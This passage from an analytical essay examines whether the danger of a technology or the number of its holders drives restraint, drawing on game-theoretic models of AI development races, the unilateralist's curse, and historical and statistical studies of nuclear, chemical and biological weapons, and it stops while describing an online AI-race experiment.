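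Firms in Bova and colleagues' model gain most from signing a pledge when the competition is most dangerous, so danger can indirectly produce restraint by making an agreement more attractive. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, which presumably gets harder as the number of competitors grows. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break the pledge.

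### Racing towards something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the scholar who wrote with Riker about nuclear proliferation.)

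They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. The firms race even above that number. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In an invented example, the firm that builds AGI gets a payoff of 10 and the others get 0, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case every firm gets −20. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, which is 4. If more firms enter and the chance rises to 40%, the winner's expected payoff falls to −2. A firm that loses the race, or drops out while the others continue, has an expected payoff of −8. Winning is therefore still better than losing, even though every firm would be better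 off if nobody built AGI.

A lone firm facing the same 40% risk would stop, but several firms continue, which contradicts the claim that danger restrains developers regardless of how many there are. The firms in the example understand the danger and would suffer from it themselves, so ignorance and indifference can't explain why they continue. The extra firms have also made AGI more dangerous by shifting resources away from safety, so danger and racing increase together.

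Tan reaches a similar result for two parties by assuming that the rival is already racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the number of firms determines whether they face a racing rival.

Dziuda's explanation applies most clearly to the decision to take part. A firm that has entered can still lower the chance of catastrophe by spending more on safety, because it might win. So the prospect of a worse catastrophe could make each firm somewhat more careful, even if it doesn't persuade any of them to leave.

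Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few firms, extra resources may go toward safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power might therefore increase the risk in a small industry, even if it reduces the risk in a crowded one.

A new entrant can reduce the risk if it is unusually careful. According to UChicago Harris, a public AI project in the model that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious. The number of developers therefore does not determine the risk on its own, since the effect of adding one depends on that developer's priorities. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita also points out that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

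### The hurdle for one more month of delay

A new developer often brings its own money and chips instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each developer keeps its own computing power as others join. The developers race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

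A lab tries to maximize exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B), which contains these quantities:

- H is the total hazard from all the labs over the whole period, and exp(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.
- T is the number of months the lab takes to finish.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth to the lab for each month it has to wait.
- Π is the commercial prize, which one lab wins.
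- p is this lab's chance of winning the prize.
- B is what the lab is worth without the prize, as long as there is no catastrophe.

The race also depends on the number of labs, N, and on how much a head start helps, κ. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by exp(κ).

Suppose the labs are level, and one considers taking an extra month. Let V be the amount H would fall if every lab took an extra month. Gan assumes that each lab creates 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that slows down alone reduces H by only V/N.

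The lab loses r from the month's delay because its reward comes later. The delay also reduces its chance of winning, which was 1/N, by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). The proportional loss from this second effect is that reduction times the prize Π, divided by the lab's expected reward, Π/N + B. This simplifies to κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain between them.

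The delay is worthwhile if V/N is greater than r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that V must clear:

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term grows with the number of labs, N, because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard. The second grows because each lab has more rivals that could win the prize. Although π falls as N rises, (N − 1)π still increases, so adding a lab always raises the hurdle.

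In Gan's main example, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075, and the prize is worth three times B. The hurdle is 0.5% plus 4.5% with two labs (π = 3/5), 0.75% plus 7.5% with three (π = 1/2), and 1% plus about 9.6% with four (π = 3/7). A rule that sets one pace for every lab removes both effects and leaves a hurdle of r. A lone lab would face the same hurdle because the formula also reduces to r when N is 1.

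| Labs | Hurdle (a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Going from one lab to two increases risk by far the most. A fourth lab adds little risk, partly because labs must reserve 5% of their spending for safety, which caps capability research at 95%.

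Gan describes these percentages as illustrations. The 75% is an input, and only the other rows of the table are results. It comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the hurdle for three labs is 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. No value of κ produces the assumed pace if the starting risk is below about 12%, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. The hurdle rises with the number of labs whichever starting risk is right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

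### How much danger it takes to offset rivalry

Greater danger slows the labs in Gan's model. If the hazard doubled at every stage, V would double too, while the hurdle would stay the same. But the hazard would have to be 33 times as high to offset the race and bring three labs to the pace that a lone lab chooses in the table. At that level of hazard, even the slower pace would carry about an 86% chance of catastrophe.

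Danger also restrains the labs only because safety research continues while they wait, so a lab that delays knows more about how to control its models when it reaches each new level of capability. Without that learning, slowing down would only lengthen the time during which something could go wrong, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

The prize and the shared hazard strengthen each other. If a head start no longer helped a lab win the prize, but each of the three still counted only a third of the hazard, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would fall to 33%. Neither problem alone produces anything like the full race. (If every lab immediately published all its findings, both would disappear, since nobody could get ahead.)

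So far, Gan has assumed that adding a lab does not raise the total hazard from labs working at a given pace. He also tries the alternative, in which each lab adds the same hazard however many there are. The hurdle is then about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With four or more labs, each may slow down because it has a smaller chance of winning the prize and less to gain from a head start.

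The total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, even when each lab becomes more restrained. Going from three labs to four would multiply the total hazard by 4/3 if each lab's own hazard stayed the same. Each lab would have to cut its hazard by a quarter to cancel that increase, and the labs do not slow down that much.

Rivalry also limits what one careful lab can achieve. If one of three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

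Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that competitors will slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the size of the prize. When N labs are nearly level and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). If it is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with five, more than fifteen times. Rivals are therefore more likely to take advantage of a developer that slows down first when there are many of them.

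### One mistaken holder is enough

More holders can mean more danger even if none of them is racing. By the formula in the first section, if holders each have an independent 5% chance of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one takes it is about 23% with five holders and 64% with twenty. To keep that chance at 5% with twenty holders, each one's probability would have to be 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%, which is roughly a twentieth of what it could be for a lone holder.

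Bostrom and colleagues derive each holder's probability of taking the step from honest mistakes. In their model of the unilateralist's curse, each well-meaning holder estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if its own estimate is positive. The table shows the chance that at least one holder takes a step that is actually harmful, assuming normally distributed errors and measuring the harm in standard deviations of the error.

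| True value of the step | One holder | Four holders | Twenty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 97% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Danger and the number of holders both have large effects here. A step with a value of −3 is less likely to be taken with twenty holders than a step with a value of −1 is with one, because hardly anybody mistakes something so harmful for something good. This supports the danger explanation, but only when the harm is large compared with the errors, and the errors may grow with the harm. If the harm and the typical error both double, the probabilities stay the same.

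Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that people reach very different conclusions about rare catastrophes because they have little data and rely on theoretical models. He thinks the curse is worst for such risks, for new technologies and in areas with little regulation, and that future AI belongs in all three groups.

Elsewhere he is less worried, because institutions that developed to solve other problems also restrain lone actors. Many cities could probably afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, but it is hard to imagine a city doing so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Long international negotiations make governments share what they know, so the most optimistic government is less likely to act on its own estimate.

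The LessWrong reply that fallible agents can allow for their own errors also has some mathematical support. A holder's decision matters only if all the others have decided against the step, so each holder should doubt its own favourable estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a holder acts on it. If steps are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as much as the errors do, the threshold is 0 for one holder, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four holders, using this threshold would reduce the chance that any of them takes a step worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, below the 16% for a single holder.

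More holders would then mean less risk, but only if each knows roughly how many others there are and applies the rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way, and suggest simpler methods such as a majority vote or deferring to existing institutions. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and did so until a conference set guidelines the next year.

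One of their historical examples shows how thinking about other holders can have the opposite effect. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. Because of the danger, he vowed to tell nobody, even though he assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

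### When holders do not decide independently

The 64% figure for twenty holders assumes that they decide independently. Without that assumption, if each acts with probability 5%, the chance that at least one acts can be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if all twenty always make the same decision, and 100% if exactly one of them acts every time, with each equally likely to be the one.

Holders who rely on the same evidence will be closer to the first case. Suppose that all twenty share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that at least one acts then falls to about 35%, but the chance that all twenty act together rises from almost zero to 2.5%. If one holder can cause the whole disaster, only the chance that at least one acts matters, so correlation makes the world safer. If the harm grows with the number who act, the higher chance that all twenty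 act matters too.

AI developers train similar systems and read much of the same research, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. This overlap makes it less likely that one of them is uniquely reckless, but it would also make a vote among them less useful. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to correct biases only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

Decisions can also be linked because holders react to each other, as they do in a race. Suppose each of the twenty holders has a 5% chance of acting unprovoked, and once one acts, all the others follow. The chance that somebody acts is still 64%, but each holder's own chance of acting has risen from 5% to 64%, even though none has become worse at judging the danger.

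## Historical and statistical evidence from weapons of mass destruction

In historical cases, unlike in models, the danger of a weapon rarely increases while the number of holders stays fixed. Three cases come close to separating the two. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In the Second World War, several countries had chemical weapons, but some of their opponents did not. From the 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after the United States had given them up. Political scientists have also statistically compared states with and without nuclear weapons, but there are very few nuclear states to study.

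### The American nuclear monopoly

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. It was the only country with nuclear weapons, and so faced no threat of nuclear retaliation, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Yet it did not use the weapon again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Each bomb was about as powerful in 1948 as in 1945, so neither the danger nor the number of holders can explain why the United States used the bomb in 1945 and not in 1948.

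One explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly is that it had few bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. The military kept them in pieces, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. But in August 1945 the United States had used its only two bombs within days of their being ready. A small stockpile therefore does not by itself prevent use, though it does make war against a country as large as the Soviet Union less attractive.

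The Soviet army was another reason for caution, since even the only holder of a weapon can fear retaliation by other means. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They thought the bombing might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but that it would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

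The political situation had changed too. In 1945 the United States was fighting a war that it badly wanted to end, and most Americans supported the bombing. In 1948 it was at peace and had sent most of its soldiers home. Using the bomb then would have started a war that the European allies would have had to endure.

There is also some evidence of moral aversion. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his permission. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. During the Berlin blockade Truman told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But in September 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, recorded Truman's assurance that he would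 use the bomb again if he had to. His aversion seems to have raised the threshold for use without ruling it out.

All four explanations probably contributed, but we cannot tell from a single case how much each did. Only the moral explanation resembles the danger explanation, and even that concerns harm to others, not to the holder. The monopoly also counts against the view that only the threat of retaliation restrains anyone, since the United States held back for four years when no one could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It did not use them in the Korean War either, which began after the first Soviet test, so the arrival of a second holder made no obvious difference to use.

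Rivalry did affect the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, outweighing an explicit argument that the weapon was too dangerous. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop it. The majority argued that there was no limit to its power and that it might become a weapon of genocide. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to proceed. According to officials who were present, he asked whether the Russians could build one, was told that they could, and said that this left the United States no choice.

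### Chemical weapons in the Second World War

Poison gas injured around a million soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. By the early 1940s Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan all had stocks, yet none of them used gas on a large scale on European battlefields.

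Germany's behaviour fits the retaliation explanation particularly well, because only Germany had the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which were much deadlier than anything the Allies had. German chemists had discovered them, and the Allies knew nothing about them. By the usual account, Hitler asked the chemist Otto Ambros in 1943 what the other side could do, and Ambros told him that the Allies could make far more mustard gas than Germany and probably knew about nerve agents as well. Ambros was wrong about the nerve agents, but Hitler did not use Germany's. He may have been restrained by how many holders he believed there were, rather than how many there actually were.

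Moral revulsion cannot explain Hitler's restraint. In the same years, his government used gas to murder well over a million people in the death camps, and the victims could not retaliate.

British leaders also considered using gas. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of using it and dismissed moral objections. They advised against it because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate against British cities and Allied troops.

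The threat of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint over gas, because it failed to prevent Britain and Germany from eventually bombing each other's cities in the same war. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro compares city bombing, submarine warfare and gas, and attributes the different outcomes mainly to military culture. Air forces had built themselves around bombing, while armies thought gas was a nuisance that did not suit the way they wanted to fight. Armies had trained and equipped themselves poorly for gas, so when leaders raised the possibility of using it, their generals were unprepared and reluctant.

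Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that this unreadiness itself needs explaining, since armies overcame their doubts about many other awkward new weapons. In his account, politicians and soldiers had come to see gas as illegitimate, which discouraged them from investing in it. Legro and Price therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a norm could have worked partly by leaving armies unprepared years before anyone had to decide whether to use gas.

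Japan offers the best comparison. From 1937 its forces used gas many times against China, which had none, but not on any comparable scale against the United States, which had plenty. In 1942 President Roosevelt publicly threatened to retaliate if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other ally. Japan had the same weapon in both cases, and only the enemy differed. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 follows the same pattern, as does Iraq's against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s.

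China and the United States differed in other ways, though. Chinese soldiers often had no gas masks, so gas was more useful against them than it would have been against Americans. The Japanese army's contempt for the Chinese probably mattered too.

American conduct in 1945 is harder to explain by fear of retaliation alone. Japan had little ability by then to reply with gas against American forces, and some American officers wanted to use gas on Japanese island garrisons. The government did not, although it burned Japanese cities with incendiaries and then dropped two atomic bombs. This is the reverse of what we would expect if more dangerous weapons produced more restraint, since the atomic bomb was more destructive than gas. There was a treaty against gas and two decades of public disgust at it, while the atomic bomb was new and faced neither.

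### The secret Soviet biological programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its generals saw little use for biological ones, and advisers warned that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The last reason shows how a decision not to build a weapon can depend on how many others might get it, because a country that is already strong has the most to lose when a dangerous capability becomes cheap.

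In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. It then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

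Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that biological weapons would harm their own people. Smallpox spreads from person to person, so an outbreak could easily have returned to the country that started it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the work, though the accident later led it to move production to a new plant in Kazakhstan.

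The American withdrawal should also have made restraint easier for the Soviet Union, had it believed the withdrawal was real. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that many Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating, a suspicion that earlier American deception operations may have encouraged. The case is therefore compatible with the racing explanation, in which a developer's restraint depends on whether it thinks its rival has stopped. It is much harder to reconcile with the claim that a sufficiently dangerous weapon makes anyone who could build it cautious. The Soviet Union showed very little restraint in building these weapons but did show restraint in using them, as there is no confirmed case of their use.

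### Do more nuclear states make a crisis safer?

Historians can look closely at a single decision, but several explanations usually fit it. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing many cases statistically. A regression estimates how strongly an outcome, such as war, is associated with one factor, such as possession of nuclear weapons, when other measured factors are the same.

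In a 2007 article, Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley studied international crises using records from the International Crisis Behavior project. They found that a crisis was more likely to end without violence if it involved a nuclear-armed state, and that war became even less likely as the number of nuclear-armed participants rose. The result held when they controlled for the participants' other military strength. At first sight, this strongly supports the checking version of the distribution explanation.

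However, Asal and Beardsley counted the nuclear states involved in each crisis, not those in the world. They warned that their results do not mean that adding nuclear states to a crisis can prevent war, or that the spread of nuclear weapons carries no other risks. A state that acquires nuclear weapons may have less violent crises but more of them.

They also studied only crises that happened. If leaders avoid confrontations that seem likely to lead to nuclear war, those that occur will be unusually safe, however the participants behave during them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists this selection problem alongside the difficulties of choosing cases and working out what would have happened otherwise.

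*Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and allowed for two such selection effects. It found that opponents of nuclear states were still less inclined to use violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. The first finding shows restraint by the holder's opponents and is little help in judging whether the holder is careful. *Nuclear Presence and Crisis Escalation Stability*, a master's thesis by Sanchez, used the same crisis records and found no significant link between the presence of a nuclear state and escalation. A thesis deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed article, but the disagreement suggests that the result depends on how researchers set up the analysis.

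### Wars between pairs of states

Other researchers compare pairs of states. Each observation is a pair-year, such as France and Britain in 1970, and the outcome is whether the two fought that year. Going from no nuclear states in a pair to one adds a dangerous weapon, but nuclear retaliation becomes possible only when both states have nuclear weapons.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that military disputes and war were more likely when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply. These are the results that Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's argument for selective proliferation needs. His data contain the following observations:

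| Pair | Pair-years with war | Pair-years without war | Rate of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear | 0 | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 | 0.014% a year |

Pairs of nuclear-armed states fought no wars in 805 pair-years, but war is so rare that this would have been the likely result anyway. At the rate for all other pairs, they would have fought about 0.11 wars on average, with a 90% chance of fighting none. Zero wars would be surprising at the usual 5% level only if nuclear pairs would otherwise have fought at a rate of at least about 0.37% a year, 27 times the rate for other pairs. That rate is plausible for the United States and the Soviet Union, but not for Britain and France.

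Bell and Miller (2015) re-analysed this evidence in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. Earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, which corresponds to a coefficient of about −14.8 on the logarithmic scale that such regressions use. In a post on the LSE's social science blog before their article was published, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed this estimate to a computational error.

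The underlying difficulty, called separation, arises when one factor perfectly predicts an outcome. If no nuclear pair ever goes to war, the best-fitting coefficient is minus infinity, and any finite number a computer prints depends on how its calculation stopped. A common remedy is to add a little prior information, which in the simple table above means adding half an observation to each cell. Nuclear pairs then appear about four and a half times *more* likely to fight than other pairs. The same 805 peaceful pair-years can therefore produce an enormous pacifying effect or the opposite, depending on the method. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) shows that the usual remedy often shrinks estimates more than even a very sceptical researcher would.

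With their preferred methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They were also neither more nor less belligerent at lower levels of conflict, after accounting for how much each pair had fought before both acquired nuclear weapons. The data contain too few nuclear pairs and wars to rule out a large effect. Bell and Miller point out that most nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since many are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. They allow that nuclear weapons may still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

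Bell and Miller's results also differ from Rauchhaus's for pairs with one nuclear state, which they found had more low-level conflict but not more wars. They favour the explanation that a state's interests expand once it has nuclear weapons, so it comes into conflict with countries it had not fought before. Under the danger explanation, one would not expect a sole holder to get into more fights, although these fights were conventional.

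Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, re-analysed Bell and Miller's data and doubts that finding. Bell and Miller had treated all pairs of states as comparable, including thousands that had nothing to fight over. When Suh allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive became much weaker. Suh still found that other states were less likely to start disputes with nuclear states. This finding is better evidence for deterrence than the record of wars, because disputes are more common. But it again shows caution in a nuclear state's opponents, not in the nuclear state itself.

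### Finding pairs that are comparable

In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) show how misleading a comparison of all pairs of states can be. They scored the seriousness of military conflict between each pair in each year from 1954 to 2010, with zero meaning no military dispute.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
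| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

The table links nuclear weapons with conflict, but the conflict may have come first, because states with dangerous enemies have the most reason to build the weapons. Most of the other pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which were never likely to fight, so they cannot show what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. The nuclear pairs also differ from one another, since 25 of the 44 had no recorded conflict.

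Bailo and Goldsmith therefore build an artificial comparison for each rivalry they study. For India and Pakistan, they take other pairs of countries with a similar level of conflict before 1990, which they treat as the year Pakistan became a nuclear state. They weight these pairs so that their combined level of conflict follows the real rivalry's pattern before 1990 as closely as possible. The combined level after 1990 is their estimate of how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had if they had not both had nuclear weapons.

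India and Pakistan had more conventional conflict than this estimate. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though the North Korean data cover only a few years. Bailo and Goldsmith had expected nuclear weapons to increase conflict most when the weaker side cares more about the dispute, because fear of nuclear war stops the stronger side from using its full strength. Both Pakistan, in Kashmir, and North Korea fit this description, but conflict did not increase as expected in the North Korean case. The effect of a second nuclear state therefore varies between rivalries, and the prediction held in two of the three cases, which is modest support for any theory that explains the variation.

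Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose soon after 1945 but did not clearly jump again once both had nuclear weapons. China and the Soviet Union had little conflict while only the Soviet Union had them, and considerably more after China's first test in 1964. But the two countries, allies in the 1950s, had fallen out before China had the bomb, so the increase may not have been caused by the addition of a second holder.

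Even the claim that nuclear states have never fought a war depends on how one defines war. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and the fighting passed the usual threshold for a war of 1,000 battle deaths. Counting Kargil as one war in Bailo and Goldsmith's 1,115 pair-years gives a rate of about 0.09% a year, more than six times the rate for other pairs in Rauchhaus's table. With so few observations, classifying one conflict differently can reverse the comparison.

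The Kargil war stayed small partly because Indian forces did not cross the line dividing Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two explanations by specialists on the region. Paul Kapur attributes the restraint to the government's wish for international support, citing India's army chief at the time. Sumit Ganguly doubts that foreign opinion could have outweighed an angry public and an approaching election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons restrained India. Scholars still disagree about which explanation is right, even though the decision is recent and people who took part have talked about it.

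### Experience with the weapons

The number of holders can affect restraint because new holders are inexperienced. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz, 2009) found that a state that had recently acquired nuclear weapons was significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with one of its own, and its opponents were more likely to respond to its challenges. Both effects reversed as the state gained experience with the weapons.

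If that is right, studies that record only whether a state has nuclear weapons group new nuclear states with experienced ones. Each new holder is also a beginner, so some of the danger that people attribute to the number of holders may fade once the weapons stop spreading. However, the calmer behaviour of old nuclear states may reflect which states they are rather than how long they have had the weapons. The five that have had them longest, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and an unrecognised newcomer might not become calmer over time.

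Restraint can also shift conflict from direct wars to indirect ones, in which states fight through others. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflicts. When they included a measure of indirect conflict, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. A study that counts only direct wars may therefore overstate restraint by missing conflict that has become indirect.

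### Why better statistics cannot settle the question

At most ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. The 44 nuclear pairs are not independent cases, because each state appears in several pairs and one government's habits can affect all of them. The years within a pair are not independent either, so another 40 years of peace between Britain and France would add 40 observations but almost no information about deterrence.

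States also choose whether to build the weapons, and their reasons are linked to the conflicts that researchers want to explain. Researchers can't break that link by assigning nuclear weapons at random, and statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences. A government's fear or ambition when it decided to build is hard to measure and may affect its later behavior.

Nuclear war is the outcome that matters most, but no war between nuclear states has become nuclear, so researchers study crises, disputes and conventional wars instead, assuming that these reveal something about the risk. Even these results are fragile because the samples are small. One prominent study found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal is more likely to get its way in a crisis. *Survivability not superiority* kept that study's judgments about its 26 disputes but recalculated the uncertainty in the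 estimate, and the advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level. In the new analysis, success was linked more consistently to having an arsenal that could survive an attack than to having a larger one. This tentatively supports Waltz, who thought relative numbers unimportant once a state had a survivable arsenal.

A more basic limitation is that the studies of pairs of states record only whether each state has nuclear weapons, so they count an early atomic bomb the same as an arsenal of hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful. They can estimate the effect of adding a nuclear state to a pair but not the effect of making the weapons more destructive, so they cannot compare the effects of danger and distribution.

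### Restraint in building

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, which is restraint in the strict sense. *Almost nuclear* (2015), whose dataset covers 1939 to 2012, counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to make a bomb, about three times as many as built one. The bomb's destructiveness cannot explain why some built it and others did not, because it was the same for all of them. Alliances may explain it better. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection and would have risked losing it by building a bomb, whereas Israel and Pakistan had dangerous neighbours and no such guarantee.

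Other states can discourage a government from building nuclear weapons, sometimes by force. A cross-national analysis summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research project, found that the closer a state comes to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of being attacked. The risk drops sharply once it has them, but not below the level for states that never tried. Beardsley and Asal likewise found that states with nuclear programmes were more prone to crises. A government close to acquiring the weapons therefore has reason both to stop and to finish quickly.

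Nuclear weapons also did not lead the main rivals to build fewer conventional weapons. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums on conventional forces every year because neither trusted the other to show restraint. This spending, the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet biological programme are together strong evidence that danger alone does not reliably stop governments from building weapons. They have held back more often when they had protection from an ally, a substitute weapon, or reason to fear how others would react.

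### Restraint in use

Holders have been much more careful about using these weapons. From 1945 to 2010, nuclear-armed states fought sixteen wars against states without nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons in none of them. These opponents could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of their doing so cannot explain the restraint. If the chance of nuclear use was the same and independent in each war, it could still have been as high as 17% per war, the upper limit at 95% confidence. In some cases, the nuclear-armed state may also have held back because its opponent had nuclear-armed allies or because it could win easily with conventional weapons.

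Chemical weapons give the clearest sign that a victim's ability to retaliate matters, because Japan treated two enemies so differently during the same years. A similar effect is plausible for nuclear weapons, but the statistics do not establish it. The evidence is weaker still that restraint keeps growing as a third, fourth or tenth state acquires nuclear weapons. Asal and Beardsley's findings on crises support that idea, but Horowitz's findings on new nuclear states count against it, at least for those states' first years with the weapons.

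The evidence also does not support the view that danger alone explains restraint in use. Governments used atomic bombs in 1945 while holding back gas, and later refrained from using even small nuclear weapons. Restraint seems to have depended on how people regarded each weapon as well as on how many people it could kill. Some of this restraint appears to last even when no rival can retaliate with the same weapon, but it developed for particular weapons, after their first use had shown the world what they did.

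## Experiments on danger, rivalry and restraint

In experiments where volunteers play for money, researchers can set the level of danger and the number of rivals. The drawback is that the stakes are small, since a participant who causes a disaster loses only a few pounds or euros.

### A race in which only the winner can be hurt

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online in a simple AI race. Each volunteer acted as a company competing with the other for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

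In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further then won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, they split it.

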